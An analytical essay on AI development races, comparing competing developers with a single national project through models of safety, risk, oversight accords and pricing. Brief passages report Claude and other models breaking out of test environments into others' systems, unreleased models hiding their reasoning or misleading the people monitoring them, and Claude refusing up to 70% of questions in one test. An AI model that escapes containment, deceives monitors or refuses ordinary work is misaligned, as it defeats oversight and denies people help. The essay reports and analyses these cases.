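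If developers published every capability finding immediately, the whole gap would in theory disappear, because each discovery would reach all of them at once and nobody could get ahead. A developer that did more research would bring forward everyone's finishing date and raise everyone's hazard in the same proportion, so it would weigh the two just as a common rule does. This requires developers to withhold nothing, even for a few months. Gan notes that real releases are delayed, that companies keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. The calculation also leaves out criminals, who could use the same findings.

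### A lower estimate of the risk

Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| | 75% case | 25% case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe when racing | 75% | 25% |
| Chance under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| V needed to persuade a racing developer | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Part of the gap due to the prize, averaged over both orders | 65% | 44% |

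Racing is still more dangerous, but the case for a common rule is weaker than in the main case. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, the rule would lengthen the takeoff period by 30 months, to about 48 months. This would lower the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 points for the 51 extra months in the main case.

The calibration stops working when the full-speed risk is below about 12%. The value of a month is then so low that developers would put more than half their compute into capability research even if a lottery decided the prize, so no value of k produces the assumed 50%. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5% to 10%, below that threshold. They did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, when the risk should be higher, but they leave real doubt about whether the main calibration describes the world these researchers expect.

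It also fails if the full-speed takeoff takes less than about 13 months. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each extra month among dangerous models adds more risk and waiting helps less. If k keeps its original value, developers facing a 9-month or 12-month takeoff put 95% of their compute into capability research, the most the model allows. The common rule still produces a far safer result than racing.

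Gan also assumes that developers cannot change their research shares after seeing what their rivals do, and that the danger ends when the takeoff ends. Either assumption could matter more than the exact value of k.

### More developers, more speed

The hurdle rises with the number of developers. With the same prize and the same value of a head start, it is 5.0% for two developers, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four.

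| Racing developers | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures assume that an extra developer changes only the incentives, so that four developers at a given pace are no more dangerous than three. If each developer also adds a fixed amount of danger, each may do less research as their number grows. In the cases Gan calculated, with up to five developers, the total risk still rose with each added developer.

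In Gan's model, each newcomer brings its own compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, they put more of the pool into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Both models therefore support having fewer developers, for related reasons.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each would lose on average by reaching AGI. For example, suppose AGI would bring the winner $100 billion if all went well, while a catastrophe would cost every firm $200 billion, whoever caused it. At a 40% risk of catastrophe, winning is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −$20 billion. Letting a rival win at the same risk is worth −$80 billion, so each firm would still rather win. According to UChicago Harris (2026), this could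 explain why some AI leaders warn of disaster and call for regulation while investing billions in development.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner in this model, but they reduce the risk only when there are fewer firms than the critical number. Better-funded firms can then increase both safety and speed. Above the critical number, extra resources raise the risk. A limit on compute could therefore make an industry with few developers less safe. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda recommending policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

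The paper's conclusions about restraint by a single firm are also more hopeful than Gan's. If one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A cautious public project could have the same effect, so a government may not need to take over the whole industry to slow it down. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize and is modest in the main calibration.

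### Rivals who can see each other

Developers that watch their rivals may slow down without any planner or rule. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger until a firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, at which point the hazard jumps or starts to grow. *Pacing* means advancing at speed g.

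A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both race instead of pacing, each gains capability faster by 1 − g, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Let h be a constant hazard that would be as bad for the firms as the changing hazard they would face in a race. Pacing can last only if

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

A firm whose rival races regardless has more to lose by slowing down, because it gives up capability while its rival's continues to grow. Racing therefore remains stable until

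h > (1 − g)α

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two hazard thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, both firms race. Above 1, pacing is stable but permanent racing by both firms is not. Between the thresholds, either pattern can be stable. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case at 0.9 in which both firms would prefer to pace, but a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3448 per unit of initial profit by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. To pace, each firm needs to know that the other will respond by pacing too.

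Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a model, it can race for months before its rival notices, and keep the lead it gained. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing can last only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the delay.

*Racing to the Precipice* reached the opposite conclusion about openness, finding that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other. The results differ because only Fudenberg and Koh's model lets competitors react to each other. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, teams choose their level of caution once, so a team that learns it is level with a rival may cut corners to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's acceleration by speeding up too, and fear of that response keeps both of them slow. Real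 developers can also adjust their speed, but changing a research programme takes time, and each developer has more than one rival to watch.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

Competition can also make firms too slow. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that each decide whether to release a product now or test it first. Either firm's product may be unsafe, and the first firm to release a safe one keeps the larger share of the market.

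Suppose a safe product earns a total of $100 million in each period, an unsafe one costs $100 million before its maker withdraws it, and the two firms' products are so alike that they are either both safe or both unsafe. In one case, the chance that they are unsafe is 52%, tests always detect the problem, and a firm that goes first keeps 70% of the market. In the other, the chance is 62%, tests detect only 70% of unsafe products, and a firm that goes first keeps 60%. The table shows the expected profits over both periods.

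| Who releases early | Perfect tests | Imperfect tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | $24.0 million each | $3.2 million each |
| One firm | $29.6 million for it, $14.4 million for its rival | −$1.2 million for it, $15.2 million for its rival |
| Both firms | $22.0 million each | $7.0 million each |

With perfect tests, each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever the other does. Both therefore release early, although they would be better off if both waited. With imperfect tests, each firm earns more by waiting to see what happens to the other's product, so neither releases first and they miss out on the $14 million they would earn together if one did.

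Choi and colleagues find that when tests are perfect, firms are more likely to race to release if their products are similar. If one firm's product is safe, its rival's probably is too, so the firm expects to share the market and gains more by releasing first. Leading AI models tend to make the same mistakes, which could make competition more hurried as well as less informative. Sometimes waiting and racing are both stable outcomes, and a firm releases early only because it expects its rival to.

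Firms that wait longer than would maximise their joint profit may not be waiting too long for society. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to the public is large and the two periods have similar weight, welfare is highest if both firms wait. Their argument about learning from a rival also requires that someone survives the failure and can withdraw the product, so it applies better to a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice than to a catastrophe that ruins every developer at once.

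### A single project that undervalues safety

With N = 1, Gan's formula gives a hurdle of r, the same as under a common rule. A single project would therefore slow down as much as developers under that rule, even if it cared only about its own profits, because it would have no rivals to beat and would bear all the hazard it created, up to the value of its own business.

A planner for society would still choose differently from Gan's coordinator, which maximises the developers' joint payoff and leaves out customers and everything outside the industry that a catastrophe would destroy. Suppose that finishing safely is worth $1 trillion to society, and that a catastrophe would also destroy $9 trillion of things people already have. A month's delay then costs $2.5 billion, or 0.25% of $1 trillion, but a reduction in hazard protects $10 trillion. The hurdle falls from 0.25% to 0.025%, so the planner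 should go even more slowly. But the hurdle would be higher if a month's delay cost society more than 0.25%, which could happen if people die waiting for medical treatments that AI would have discovered.

A planner that learns its objective from users' ratings, which say little about rare disasters, might count only a fraction f of the true hazard. The planner would then accept another month only when fV is at least r, or

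V ≥ r/f

Some values of f lead to hurdles for which Gan has already calculated the outcome.

| Fraction of the hazard the planner counts | V needed for another month | Compute used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |
| One-third | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| One-eleventh | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| One thirty-third | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |

A planner who counts a third of the hazard still does far better than three racing developers, but one who counts only 3% of it does no better. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the planner has less room for error, because one who counts about a seventh of the hazard already moves as fast as the racing developers. The comparison assumes that the competing developers see the hazard correctly. If they learn from the same ratings and make the same mistake, they will race even faster than in Gan's calculation.

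A planner that undercounts harm may still release products at the right time, because it may undercount benefits as well. Choi and colleagues show this for a single company. Suppose a safe product would bring the company $10 billion and its customers another $20 billion, so the company receives a third of the benefit. It releases at the right time if it also pays for a third of any harm, too early if it pays for less, and too late if it pays for more. By the same reasoning, a planner's timing is right if its learned objective captures the same share of harms as of benefits. An objective based on users' choices probably captures a larger share of the benefits, since many of the people an accident would hurt are not users.

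### A single project with a foreign rival

A national project ends only the domestic race. Suppose three American developers face one foreign developer of equal strength. By Gan's figures, four racing developers have an 81% chance of catastrophe. Merging the three American developers would leave two and lower the chance to 53%. A common rule covering everyone would lower it much further, to 6%.

Even 53% may be optimistic, because each developer in Gan's model has the same compute however many developers there are. A merged American project would have the combined compute of all three developers and could use it to move faster. The foreign government might also respond by giving its own developers more compute.

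Even a foreign rival that is somewhat behind puts pressure on the leader. When Gan's formula for the prize is applied to two developers, a rival six months behind gives the leader about 84% as much reason to hurry as one that is level, and a rival a year behind gives about two-thirds as much. This calculation treats the foreign project as a commercial competitor, but a government that fears for its security may care more about staying ahead than any company does.

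According to the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, people who defend the present pace often argue that if one country doesn't build advanced AI, another will. In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan accepts that a country which slows down alone is exposed to foreign progress, but finds that both countries gain if they slow down together. Such an agreement holds only while each country has time to respond if the other secretly breaks it. Rivals of similar strength have less time to respond, so they need to detect violations sooner.

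Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, two national projects could slow down without a treaty, provided both governments considered the risk high enough and could see each other's progress. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments begin by telling each other where their main AI data centres are and what their unreleased models can do.

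## Evidence on safety under competition and state control

Models of racing assume that developers judge the benefits and drawbacks of speed correctly. People, companies and governments may be more or less careful than the models predict.

### A race between pairs of players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play the heads of two companies racing to develop a technology, and analysed the choices of 338 players. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

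An unsafe choice also earned more in each round. It earned 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe choice earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, which the players split if they tied. But players who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who had chosen unsafe development every time, and half that for one who had chosen it half the time.

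The table shows the average points for players who make the same choice in every round. The last column shows how often the real players chose unsafe development after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe choices by real players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
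| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose unsafe development could expect 7 points each instead of 59. Even so, neither would gain by being the only one to switch to safe development, because a safe player facing an unsafe rival gets only 5. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, racing can likewise persist at intermediate levels of risk, though caution can too.

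Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people who liked gambling would choose unsafe development more often. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved, and its members took more unsafe steps than the others.

The remaining findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to testing them in advance. The strongest is that players tended to imitate unsafe rivals. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose it, as the paper's title says, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third.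 This was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with players who were ahead more likely to choose unsafe development again.

Every player in the experiment had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would act without one. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt others too.

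### Promises that depend on rivals

Several leading developers have built a similar response to rivals into their safety policies. These policies list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will apply to models that have them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that whether it followed its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

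Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a comparable clause, under which the company would also press the American government to regulate. The third version went further, dropping the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that risks were low enough, according to a list of criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin also quotes Anthropic as saying in September 2026 that "you can't do safety from second place."

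The reasoning behind these clauses is sounder for misuse than for loss of control. If a rival's unguarded model already helps people make weapons, a second one may add little danger, because an attacker needs only one. But each company's model adds a separate risk of escaping its developer's control. If two models each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the second would raise the total risk from 5% to almost 10%, so a rival's conduct would be a poor excuse for adding that risk.

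Anthropic has also taken costly precautions that its rivals did not force on it. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei mentions delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological questions very strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that the measures on Amodei's list cost the company a good deal. A developer facing competition can evidently still be somewhat cautious, at least while it has a strong product.

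### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four layers of controls and audits that each company agreed to set up:

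1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The mention of hacking followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

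The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, although it says that turning the four layers into law may make sense later. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no common auditor and no standard way of testing, so one company's audit may be much stricter than another's. Companies don't have to publish the results, which makes it hard for customers to reward the safer ones.

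Gan expects the Accord not to slow development, because the reward for finishing first stays the same. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this. Even if audits made safety research more productive, racing developers would offset 26% to 34% of the benefit by speeding up.

The model does not account for the delay if an auditor finds a fault serious enough for the board committee to hold back an AI system until engineers have fixed it. Gan accepts that the model cannot measure how well such oversight works. A committee that knows a rival is about to release its own system will be under pressure to call the fault minor.

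### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic let outsiders examine its safety claims before it signed the Accord. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that the company had missed. *Misalignment* means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The report also argued that safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm.

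METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed these claims in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. If so, this protection weakens as the models improve. The reviewers gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell well short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not sure its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

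Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact their review. It did neither, and their conclusions did not change. But if companies can veto reviews, the published ones may give too favourable a picture.

METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. It again found that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-defined tasks, largely because of help from AI. The estimate used data from the weeks when Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down, as Chan and Huamani report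 in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies give it free use of their models.

Some of the companies' own employees are more worried than METR. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November. She described a widening gap between what the best internal models can do and what people can control. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reported that some of these models hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees disagreed about whether the problem could be fixed, and some wanted the companies to stop training new models.

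The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But both companies told Axios that safety might delay their releases. OpenAI said it had adopted new requirements, and Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

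Delaying a release protects customers but does not remove the danger from models that staff use internally, as Anthropic itself pointed out. Competition does little to reduce this danger, because customers cannot test or reject a model that a company never sells.

### How rivalry can help safety

Competing developers publish some of their safety work, even though their rivals can use it for free. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting against the company was very low but not negligible. They published the report with an internal review and a review by METR. Anthropic has since published advice on designing safety tests, in which it explains that it temporarily stopped many of its own tests involving internet access after its models broke into other systems (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety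 Scores Can Be Misleading*).

Rivals can also check each other. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more but made more mistakes. Each company learned about its models' weaknesses from a rival with no reason to overlook them. A planner could assign a second team to look for faults, but both teams would answer to the same leadership.

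Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, reports that six companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has a fund for independent safety research and an agreement to share information. Felstead warns that fear of antitrust law may discourage closer cooperation, even when it would clearly help, because an agreement between competitors to pause development could look like a plan to restrict output. Antitrust law has not prevented joint assessments, however. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents inside their organisations.

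Customers provide another incentive when a failure would hurt them directly. Between September and November 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over material their AI produced. Once one company offered this protection, the others had good reason to match it. But these promises cover the buyer's own legal risk, and buyers have much less reason to pay extra for safeguards that mainly protect other people.

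Competition also lets researchers who object to their employer's practices move to another company. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October 2026 and said publicly that the leading companies were not nearly careful enough. Moving to a rival would not have resolved his complaint, which covered the whole industry, but speaking out is still easier when one employer does not control every job in the field.

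### Plutonium at Hanford and Mayak

Hanford, in Washington state, started up in 1944 and made all of the United States' plutonium for most of its first decade. Two private contractors, DuPont and then General Electric, ran it for the government. Mayak, in the southern Urals, started up in 1948 and made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. Neither site had a domestic rival in those years.

Workers extracted plutonium by dissolving used reactor fuel in acid, which released radioactive iodine. Half of this iodine decays every eight days, so fuel becomes safer to process if it is left to cool. A quarter remains after 16 days, but only about one part in 4,000 after 96 days. During the war, Hanford's managers were in too much of a hurry to wait that long. The plant released more than 700,000 curies of the iodine between 1944 and 1957, most of it in 1945. By comparison, the 1979 accident at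 Three Mile Island released roughly 20 curies of it. Once the wartime deadline had passed, longer cooling and better filters sharply reduced Hanford's releases, even though the plant had no competitor.

In December 1949 operators at Hanford deliberately processed fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days, releasing around 8,000 curies of iodine. They were apparently testing instruments for detecting Soviet plutonium plants. People living downwind found out in 1986, when the government published thousands of pages of records. A later study found no link between residents' estimated doses and thyroid disease, but because the release was kept secret, residents had no chance to protect themselves, for instance by avoiding local milk.

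Mayak was much worse. From 1949 it poured radioactive waste into the Techa, a river that villagers drank from, and later studies found more leukaemia and other cancers among people with higher doses. When the first reactor developed faults that year, staff removed irradiated fuel by hand because the country had so little uranium. Well over a thousand workers developed chronic radiation sickness. In September 1957 the cooling failed on a tank of waste, which exploded and scattered about 2 million curies across the region. The authorities moved more than 10,000 people, many of them only after months, and did not publicly admit the accident until 1989.

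Managers at both sites had to meet targets for plutonium, which they could weigh. Illness among people living nearby might not appear for years, and it did not count against the targets. Secrecy kept away journalists, courts, independent scientists and others who might have corrected this. Mayak's workers lived in a closed city and could not easily change jobs or complain to outsiders. A national AI project could make the same mistake if it measured progress by its models' abilities and classified its accidents.

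The two sites are weaker evidence about the effect of a single controller. No private companies competed to make plutonium, so nobody can say whether they would have been more careful. Both governments hurried because of war or fear of each other, so Hanford and Mayak are examples of national projects with foreign rivals. The large difference between them shows that the political system and the treatment of workers mattered too. State programmes can also be safe. The US Navy's reactor programme is secretive and has no domestic rival, yet the Navy reports no reactor accident in more than seventy years. The programme's founder, Admiral Hyman Rickover, personally oversaw its training and safety rules for three decades.

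AI safety is also harder to measure than radioactive iodine. Hanford's engineers knew that three months of cooling would remove nearly all of the iodine, and they had instruments to check. An AI project with no rival could give its researchers more time, but the researchers would still need a reliable way to tell whether their models had become safer.

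## Prices and access for users

Whether a single project or competing developers build advanced AI would affect users mainly through price and access. Training a model costs so much more than supplying it that a price covering both excludes people who would have paid what it costs to serve them.

### One service under three kinds of owner

Suppose Q million people subscribe to an AI service when it costs P dollars a month, where

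P = 10 − Q

Serving each subscriber costs $2 a month. Training the model costs F million dollars for each month it stays in use.

A benevolent planner charges $2, and 8 million people subscribe. Their gains range from $8 for the person who values the subscription most to nothing for the person who values it least, so they gain $32 million in total. Taxpayers cover the training cost, F, which leaves a surplus of $(32 − F) million.

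A profit-seeking monopolist charges $6, the price that maximises (P − 2)(10 − P). Only 4 million people subscribe. They gain $8 million and the company makes $16 million before paying the training cost F, so the total surplus is $(24 − F) million.

If two rivals sell the same service and each chooses how many subscribers to serve given the other's number, each serves about 2.7 million and the price is $4.67. The surplus is 28.4 − 2F, where the training cost F is subtracted twice because both firms have to train a model.

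| Who runs the service | Price | Subscribers | Surplus if F is 2 | Surplus if F is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent planner | $2.00 | 8 million | $30.0 million | $25.0 million |
| Profit-seeking monopolist | $6.00 | 4 million | $22.0 million | $17.0 million |
| Two rivals | $4.67 | 5.3 million | $24.4 million | $14.4 million |

A single controller that pursues welfare gives society the best outcome at any training cost per developer, F. A single controller that pursues profit does worse than two rivals if F is below about $4.4 million, and better if F is higher. Each rival makes $7.1 million before training costs, so when F is between $4.4 million and $7.1 million, both stay in business even though society would be better off with only one. Users, though, gain more from the rivals ($14.2 million) than from the monopolist ($8 million).

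The planner can pay for training without taxes and lose little surplus. If the training cost F is $7 million, a price of $3 attracts 7 million subscribers and covers that cost exactly. The surplus is $24.5 million, half a million less than at a price of $2.

The planner's objective matters more. A planner that learned to maximise the number of users would give the service away, producing a surplus of 30 − F, close to the best possible. But if each subscriber cost $6 to serve, free access would turn a possible surplus of $8 million before training costs into a loss of $10 million. AI has both cheap and expensive uses. Information Age's *What if AI is not the new oil?* contrasts a question about the caffeine in a soft drink, which costs almost nothing to answer, with searching satellite images for a defence ministry, which takes up computing power that others want.

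### Falling prices in 2025 and 2026

Developers charge other firms by the *token*, a fragment of text that is often part of a word. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices and used benchmark scores to compare models of equal quality. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, with an uncertainty range of 10% to 59%.

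The price of any one model fell by only about 7% a year. Most of the savings came from new models that could do more for a similar price. Half of the total fall came in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and nano did. Zhu found no further fall between January and July 2026, though list prices exclude private discounts.

In September 2026 Epoch AI reported a much faster fall, to a thirteenth of the price a year earlier. Epoch tracks the lowest price for a fixed level of performance, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. A firm satisfied with last year's performance can save a great deal by switching models, but one that always wants the newest flagship may save nothing. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI priced in July 2026 at a fifth of the price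 of GPT-5.5, its flagship of eleven weeks earlier. Luna scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 7 of 10 tests of agents and professional work, but it recalled far less from long documents.

Households also benefited when Google cut its entry-level subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026).

Competition explains only part of this. Better chips and training methods lower costs for any developer, and Luna undercut OpenAI's own flagship. But a monopolist passes on less of its savings than competing firms do. If the cost of serving a subscriber in the example fell from $2 to $1, the planner would cut its price by $1, the two rivals would cut theirs by 67 cents, and the monopolist would cut its price by 50 cents.

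Customers also have several developers to choose from. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), six companies were in the top tier of the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes, in March 2026. Anthropic was first with 1,503 points and DeepSeek sixth with 1,424. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means voters would prefer Anthropic's model to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time.

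### What users gain

For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked Americans whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. In March 2026 users wanted $124.50 on average, but half would have accepted about $11. Across 115 million users, the average implies a gain of $172 billion a year. Consumers worldwide paid the leading developers an estimated $14.2 billion in 2025, so users keep most of the value. By July 2026 the gain had reached $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, although the average value per user had fallen slightly since March.

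Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, so the answers may be inflated. On the other hand, the average counts the 12% of people who refused even $500 as if they would have accepted it.

These figures measure the value of AI tools as a group, not the value of having rival developers. People who used several tools did not value access significantly more than people who used one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this may mean that the tools are close substitutes for the average user. A planner with one good chatbot could therefore preserve much of the value to users if it kept the price low. Charging $20 a month would probably drive away more than half of them.

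Businesses may lose more from having a single supplier. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that no model dominates across all uses and that the leading models change often.

### Who pays for low prices

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Its revenue therefore covered about 48 cents of every dollar it spent, and investors covered the rest. Jin adds that OpenAI had cut the prices of its latest models to win market share.

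Much of the loss probably paid for research on future models, so OpenAI's prices may cover the cost of supply but not F. But some customers cost far more than they pay. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that a $200 subscription used to its limits could cost OpenAI $14,000, according to TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay anything.

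Anthropic came much closer to covering its costs. It had made an operating profit in the second quarter, but in the same quarter as these losses it lost $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, or about 3 cents for every dollar it spent. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts the company's spending commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. To recoup such spending, Anthropic would need to increase its annual revenue to hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*.

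Investors will not cover losses forever. Developers could eliminate these losses by serving users more cheaply, by selling advertising, as OpenAI has begun to do, or by raising prices. Raising prices is hard while rivals offer close substitutes, but it becomes easier if some of them run out of money. If one of the two rivals in the example failed, the price would rise from $4.67 to $6.

The low prices of 2026 therefore make competition look better for users than it may prove to be. When an investor loses a dollar so that a user can pay a dollar less, total welfare does not increase. A planner could also subsidise users with taxpayers' money, but only while the government was willing to pay.

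### Is AI a natural monopoly?

An industry is a *natural monopoly* if one firm can supply the whole market at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. The service in the example is a natural monopoly whenever F is above zero, because two rivals would each train a model when one model would be enough. How much this matters in practice depends on how large F is compared with the market.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that AI has features of a natural monopoly. Training GPT-4 cost over $100 million and later models cost more, so a developer's average cost keeps falling as it gains users. Users also supply data that can improve the model and attract more users.

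Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the Minnesota Law Review, give four main reasons to disagree:

- Training is expensive, but the market is much larger. They compare perhaps $1 billion to train GPT-5 with more than $13 billion of revenue for OpenAI in 2025.
- Followers can catch up cheaply. DeepSeek trained a model that outperformed GPT-4 for just over $5 million, and the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a $1 billion model would cost about $44 million to match three years later.
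- Users' data matters less than it did. Developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers.
- Products differ. Some people prefer Claude's manner or ChatGPT's mathematics, and may pay for both.

Staying at the frontier costs more than their first reason implies, because a single training run is only part of the expense. In the first half of 2026, compute for training, research and internal use cost Anthropic roughly 36% of its revenue. Imitating rivals cheaply doesn't help a company that wants to lead, because the frontier has advanced by the time it catches up.

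Followers may also restrain the leaders' prices less than the essay implies. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models of equal measured intelligence, yet they handled less than 30% of the tokens, according to a passage quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Buyers evidently value something that benchmarks don't measure. This lets several developers stay in the market, as Goldstein and Salib expect, but it also lets each charge more.

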